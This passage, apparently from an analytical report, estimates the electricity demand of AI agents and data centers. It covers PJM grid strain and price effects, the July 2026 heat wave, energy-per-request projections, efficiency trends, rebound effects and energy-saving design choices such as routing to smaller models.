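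The heat wave of July 2026 showed how small the margin can be. Demand in PJM reached 162 GW on July 2 (Storrow, 2026, *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*). It would probably have passed the 2006 record of 165.6 GW if PJM hadn't paid large customers to use less. The federal government had authorized PJM to order data centers onto their backup generators "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*), but PJM did not do so.

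Mark Christie, a former federal energy regulator, told Storrow that Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, is trying to connect another 70 GW of data center load. Adding that to the July peak gives 232 GW, far above PJM's installed capacity. As with other planned projects, much of the 70 GW may never be built, but even a quarter of it would use most of the 22 GW between the July peak and installed capacity.

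Steady demand also causes problems in mild weather. Operators normally shut down power plants and transmission lines for maintenance in spring and autumn, when customers use less electricity. Souder (2026) writes in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that this lull is less dependable than it used to be, partly because most of PJM's new demand comes from data centers and other large customers.

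Data centers would need much less new capacity if they could reduce their electricity use at peak times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that cutting their yearly use by 0.25% in this way could free 76 GW on the US grid. That cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Agents that work while nobody is waiting are well suited to such pauses, but operators still have to solve the technical problems of shutting down and restarting on demand.

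Local equipment can fail even when the region has enough power. New York's grid peaked at about 31 GW on July 2 and largely got through the heat wave without incident, but the utility Consolidated Edison had to cut off 9,800 customers in New York City. Storrow attributes this to the heat and doesn't mention data centers as a cause. However, the IEA reports that the server load of AI data centers can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which puts unusual stress on local equipment.

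Air pollution depends on where the electricity comes from. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines to power Colossus 1, reportedly without pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 analysis that University of Tennessee researchers did for *TIME*. It found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. Colossus 1's share of average US load, which is less than 0.1%, doesn't reflect this local effect.

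### Electricity prices

The strongest evidence that data centers raise prices comes from PJM. The total wholesale cost of electricity there rose from $55.52 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. In the first seven months of 2026, it averaged $116.53.

PJM's capacity market shows the clearest link between data centers and electricity costs. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. The amount it buys depends on forecasts, so a planned data center can raise everyone's costs before it opens. Utility Dive (2026) reports the monitor's estimate that existing and forecast data center load added $29.4 billion to capacity costs over the last four auctions. This added cost made up $10.48, or 9%, of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026. The estimate excludes any effect on the price of the electricity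 itself or on transmission costs.

The $10.48 per megawatt-hour is about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. EIA expects the average US residential price to be 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, so if utilities passed the full amount on to households, it would be roughly 6% of a typical bill.

Nobody has traced most of the increase in wholesale costs to data centers. The price in the first seven months of 2026 was $36.96 higher than a year earlier. Even if data centers had added nothing to capacity costs in 2025, the $10.48 would explain only 28% of the increase. Energy is the largest part of the wholesale cost, and fuel accounted for 58.5% of the rise in the energy price in 2025. Capacity costs roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, and Monitoring Analytics (2026) attributes only part of that increase to data center load.

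The headline of E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) is therefore exaggerated. The 76% is the increase in the total wholesale cost between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Ostrovsky attributes up to a quarter of it to data centers. However, the article also quotes the monitor's view that the effects on customers "have been very large and are not reversible."

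However, a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky summarizes, found that states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower average retail prices. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use an especially large share of the electricity, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. More sales can lower rates because a utility spreads the fixed cost of its plants and power lines over more electricity.

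The study can't show that data centers kept prices down, since companies may choose states where electricity is cheap and plentiful. It also mostly covers years before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Capacity averaged 5.4% of PJM's monthly wholesale costs from January to May 2025 and 22.4% from June to December.

Texas is a more recent counterexample. Data centers have added a lot of demand there too, but in early 2026 its prices rose much less than PJM's, roughly in line with the national average. Some industry observers therefore blame PJM's flawed forecasts more than the electricity that data centers actually use. If they are right, the remedy would be different, but customers still pay for the capacity PJM buys even when its forecast is wrong.

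The IEA's explanation fits both sets of evidence. New demand can lower prices where a grid has spare capacity, and can raise them where supply is tight and utilities have to build more capacity. By that reasoning, the middle case's demand could have little effect on prices if companies spread it over grids with spare capacity, but a large effect if they put it all in PJM.

Who pays for new power plants and lines depends on policy. Monitoring Analytics recommends requiring large data centers in PJM to supply their own new generation, matched to the place and time of their demand. This would protect other customers from higher bills, but on-site gas generation could expose neighbors to the kind of pollution Memphis has had.

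## Projecting the estimate forward

Power plants and grid connections take years to build, so planners need to know how much power agents will use in 2030. The energy per request is changing, so multiplying today's figure by the number of requests expected in 2030 would give the wrong answer. Energy per request depends on the energy per token and the number of tokens per request, which are moving in opposite directions.

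future power = current power × growth in requests × growth in tokens per request ÷ reduction in energy per token

For example, agents at a service of ChatGPT's size draw about 0.54 GW at 150 Wh per request. Suppose that energy per token later falls to a third, tokens per request double and agent requests grow fivefold. Agents would then draw 1.8 GW. The estimate would be 5.4 GW without the efficiency gain, and a thirtieth of that, 0.18 GW, without the growth in tokens and requests.

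Most published efficiency rates are per task or per prompt, so they apply to agents only if the work stays the same, as when an agent fixes the same software bug a year later. If people give agents longer jobs, the calculation needs a separate factor for the additional tokens.

### How fast energy per task is falling

The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Elsworth and colleagues report an even faster drop at Google, where the energy of the median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The median prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, so it must have used about 8 Wh a year earlier.

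Agents may not have improved as much. Because of how Google calculates its median, moving ordinary questions to a smaller model can sharply lower it without reducing the energy used by the hardest requests. Cutting idle machines and building overhead can also save little more, since they made up only 18% of the median prompt's energy in May 2025. Eliminating both would cut the total by a factor of 1.2.

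A tenfold yearly drop can't continue for long either. After four years, it would reduce a 150 Wh agent request to 0.015 Wh, far less than a chat reply uses now. It's also unclear whether the energy used by ordinary chat has fallen tenfold since 2025. Ostrovsky's July 2026 estimate for a short message to a free chatbot, 0.6 Wh, is higher than Google's figure from the year before, though Ostrovsky's includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Companies can also use efficiency gains to run larger models or generate longer answers instead of reducing energy use.

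The energy efficiency of chips improves much more slowly than that of the whole system. In the Skeptical Science article, Hausfather cites an Epoch AI trend in which the efficiency of leading chips doubles about every two years, a gain of about 41% a year. He also gives a 150-fold gain since 2016, but doubling every two years would produce only a 32-fold gain in a decade. The larger figure probably includes the switch to less precise arithmetic, which takes less energy per operation.

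### The 8- to 20-fold estimate

Oviedo and colleagues expect a further 8- to 20-fold reduction in energy per query from improvements that are already in use somewhere or close to it. That is the total for roughly the next generation of models or hardware, and they set no date for it. They estimate the savings in three categories and test each one separately on a typical query, which uses 0.31 Wh before the improvements.

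| Category | Reduction | Typical query with this category alone | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh | Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, less precise arithmetic |
| Serving software | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh | Better caching, separate chips for prefill and decoding, sending easy queries to smaller models |
| Hardware and data center | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh | Newer chips, liquid cooling |

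Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives a 3.4-fold reduction, and multiplying the high ends gives 125-fold. The high result is unrealistic because the savings overlap. For example, once a small model handles most queries, sending the easy ones to a small model saves little more. Each range also runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so all three categories are unlikely to reach their high ends together.

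Oviedo and colleagues instead combine moderate values. Their cautious case multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2 for serving and 2.5 for the model, which gives about an 8-fold reduction. Their optimistic case multiplies 2, 2.5 and 4, which gives 20-fold. The lowest values in the table give less than half the cautious reduction, so the cautious case isn't a minimum. The optimistic case is close to the 21-fold reduction that comes from multiplying the three separate results in the table, so it assumes that the gains barely overlap.

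For a service's daily total, the team assumes a smaller efficiency gain of 1.5 to 3 times. That cuts the energy for a billion queries, one in ten of them long, from 1.7 to 0.8 GWh, only slightly above the 0.73 GWh that a billion ordinary queries would use without any improvement. Roughly doubling efficiency would therefore offset nearly all the extra energy the long queries use.

Agents could gain more or less than this, because the estimate assumes much shorter inputs than a coding agent's.

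### How fast use is growing

Token use is growing faster than the number of people using AI. Rijo reports that Google's Gemini app went from 650 million monthly users to more than a billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rise of 54%. Over the same year, the number of tokens that developers and businesses processed through Google's interfaces more than quadrupled. The number of tokens processed across all of Google's products grew almost sevenfold in the year to May.

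These totals can't show how much tokens per request have grown, because they also include new customers and additional requests. Attributing the whole increase to tokens per request and then adding growth in requests would count some of the increase twice.

The number of ChatGPT users has grown by about 50% a year since mid-2025. At that rate, a service with 4.3 billion requests a day would reach search-scale volume in just under three years. If each person kept sending the same number of requests, the service would need about 3.8 billion weekly users by then, so some of the growth would probably have to come from heavier use per person.

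People can easily use more electricity with agents because one person can run several at once. Hausfather averaged 3 kWh a day but used 11 kWh on his heaviest day, when he had parallel agents working on a large geospatial analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that Google is also adding agents to its search box for ongoing research projects such as apartment hunting. A single request like that could keep an agent working for days.

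Human reading time limits how much text chat needs to generate. In the IEA presentation, Kauf notes that the electricity data centers use today could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Agents don't have this limit because they read most of their text themselves.

Electricity use gives a rough estimate of how much total work has grown. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold and all of that electricity went to such tasks, the amount of work grew 15-fold. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users, so heavier use and new applications would account for the remaining factor of five. The real increase was probably smaller, because some of the electricity went to training, which may not have become more efficient at the same rate.

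### Serving search-scale demand with 5 GW

Suppose a company wants to answer 13.7 billion agent requests a day with an average of 5 GW. That much power would be a large but imaginable share of future supply. *How much electricity does AI consume?* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 GW. The IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030, to an average of about 53 GW.

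At that volume, 5 GW allows 8.8 Wh for each request. Reaching that from 150 Wh takes a 17-fold cut, and reaching it from KAIST's 348 Wh takes a 40-fold cut. If the tasks stay the same, the published rates give very different waiting times:

| Rate of improvement | Time from 150 Wh | Time from 348 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| 33-fold a year, Google's median prompt | 10 months | 13 months |
| Tenfold a year, the IEA's rate per task | 15 months | 19 months |
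| Doubling every two years, chips alone | 8 years | 11 years |

Oviedo and colleagues give no date for the reduction they expect. It would lower 150 Wh to between 7.5 and 19 Wh, and only the low end of that range meets the target. It would lower 348 Wh to between 17 and 44 Wh.

Part of the 40-fold cut comes from correcting KAIST's figure for batching and overhead, so the cut is easier than it looks. The correction lowers the figure to between 52 and 209 Wh, which leaves a further 6- to 24-fold cut to reach the target. The 8- to 20-fold estimate starts from a server that already uses batching, so its savings would come on top of the correction.

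Some agent requests already meet the 8.8 Wh target. Couch's median coding session used about 8 Wh per message. A company could therefore reach the target without better technology by keeping most requests short, but its service would be more limited.

Growth in tokens per request lengthens all of these times:

years to target = log(required cut) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain ÷ yearly growth in tokens per request)

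If energy per token falls tenfold a year while tokens per request triple, energy per request falls 3.3-fold a year, and getting from 150 to 8.8 Wh takes 2.4 years instead of 1.2. If tokens per request also grow tenfold a year, each request still uses 150 Wh and search-scale volume still needs 86 GW. If only chips improve, energy per request would never fall to 8.8 Wh with tokens per request growing more than 41% a year.

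### The rebound effect

Better efficiency can increase demand. When a service becomes cheaper to run, its operator can lower the price or raise usage limits, and people use it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (*Expert Assessment*, 2025) uses the term direct rebound when greater efficiency leads people to use the same AI system more often or more extensively.

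Rebound is usually measured as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. Suppose a service draws 10 GW and an improvement halves the energy used per request. If the number of requests stayed the same, the improvement would save 5 GW. If the lower cost leads people to send 50% more requests, the service draws 7.5 GW and loses half of the expected saving, so the rebound is 50%. If requests double from their original number, the whole saving is lost and the rebound is 100%. A rebound above 100% is called backfire, meaning total energy use rises.

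*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which energy efficiency improved by 5% in every sector. The rebound was 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, so energy use fell by 3.5% and 2.5%, respectively. A study of Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%. Efficiency saved some energy in both cases, but these results are for whole economies and may be a poor guide to a new technology whose use is growing this fast.

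*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that each tenfold fall in the cost of AI expands the market more than tenfold. It therefore expects backfire, where efficiency gains raise total energy use. But rapid growth in use doesn't prove this, because models have also become more capable, and people would probably have used them more even at the old price. Prices can also fall for reasons other than energy savings, so a fall in price isn't a reliable measure of efficiency.

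### Whether efficiency will restrain demand

Oviedo and colleagues expect efficiency to slow the growth in energy use, and point to earlier forecasts that ignored it. A 1999 forecast warned that the internet could use half of the US grid's electricity by 2010, but data centers peaked at around 2%. A 2015 projection put data centers at 8,000 TWh in 2030, more than a quarter of the world's electricity, while the newer estimates they cite are 600 to 800 TWh.

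Those newer estimates may already be too low, since the IEA now projects 950 TWh for 2030. Even compared with that figure, the 2015 projection would be more than eight times too high. These failures are a good reason not to hold energy per request constant in a long-range forecast, but we can't tell from them how quickly agents will become more efficient.

Hausfather, by contrast, argues that if the past decade's 150-fold gain in chip efficiency were going to reduce AI's energy use, it would have done so by now. Ostrovsky similarly finds that larger models and the demand they attract have outweighed the savings. Data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year.

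The two views can be reconciled, because efficiency can slow growth without stopping it. Oviedo and colleagues acknowledge that rebound could raise total use. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that the workload of data centers in general rose by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20% to 70%, so energy per unit of work fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.7.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what counts as demanding use. In the Microsoft team's improved scenario, 13.7 billion queries a day, with one in ten long, would need about 0.46 GW. If agents handle one request in ten, the estimate is 8.9 GW, 19 times as much, mainly because Hausfather's average prompt uses far more energy than the Microsoft team's long query. Someone who expects agents to do short tasks can reasonably worry much less than someone who expects them to work like Hausfather's.

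Until about 2030, construction may matter more than either view. Ritchie points out that the IEA's four scenarios for that year, including one with faster efficiency gains, all fall within about 100 TWh of the central projection, because construction times and shortages limit how many data centers can open. If supply stays this tight, better efficiency will mostly determine how many requests the available power can serve. For those years, it makes sense to start with the power a company is likely to have, as in the 5 GW example, and work backward to the energy per request.

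### Design choices that save energy now

Operators can already reduce the energy agent requests use by choosing smaller models. Hausfather estimates that smaller models use 5 to 7 times less energy per token than the most capable ones, although he infers this from prices. Oviedo and colleagues cite 10- to 100-fold savings for small models on some mathematics, coding and agent tasks. The saving per request is lower if the smaller model needs more attempts.

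Routing sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. The Microsoft paper cites routing systems that kept 97% of response quality at a quarter to half of the cost. It also estimates that letting a model skip reasoning when a question doesn't need it can cut a query's energy use by a factor of five or more.

The savings from routing easy requests to a small model depend on how much energy those requests use, not just how many there are. Suppose the small model uses a sixth as much energy for the same request. If easy and hard requests originally used the same amount, moving 80% of requests would lower the mean from 150 to 50 Wh. But easy requests tend to be short. If that 80% accounts for 20% of the energy, the mean falls only to 125 Wh.

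Limiting the number of steps helps with the long requests that routing misses. An agent rereads its earlier work at every call, so later calls process more tokens, and cutting them saves a disproportionate share of the total. If the input starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 300 at each step, stopping after 10 calls instead of 20 cuts the total input by 69%, though much of that input would have been cache reads, which use little energy. The limit has to leave enough steps for most tasks, since an agent that stops just before finishing has wasted the energy it used, and the user may start again.

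Operators can also shorten the text a model writes at each step. Oviedo and colleagues cite methods that reduce reasoning by up to 40% while keeping good accuracy. Another method, which discards weak lines of reasoning, cut queries to about a fifth of their length.

Together, these measures could save a lot of energy, but probably not enough to reach 8.8 Wh per request without further technical progress. If step limits and shorter reasoning halved the energy of a 150 Wh request, and routing then moved half of the remaining work to a model that uses a sixth as much energy, the mean would be 44 Wh. Serving search-scale volume would then take 25 GW instead of 86 GW, still five times the 5 GW target.
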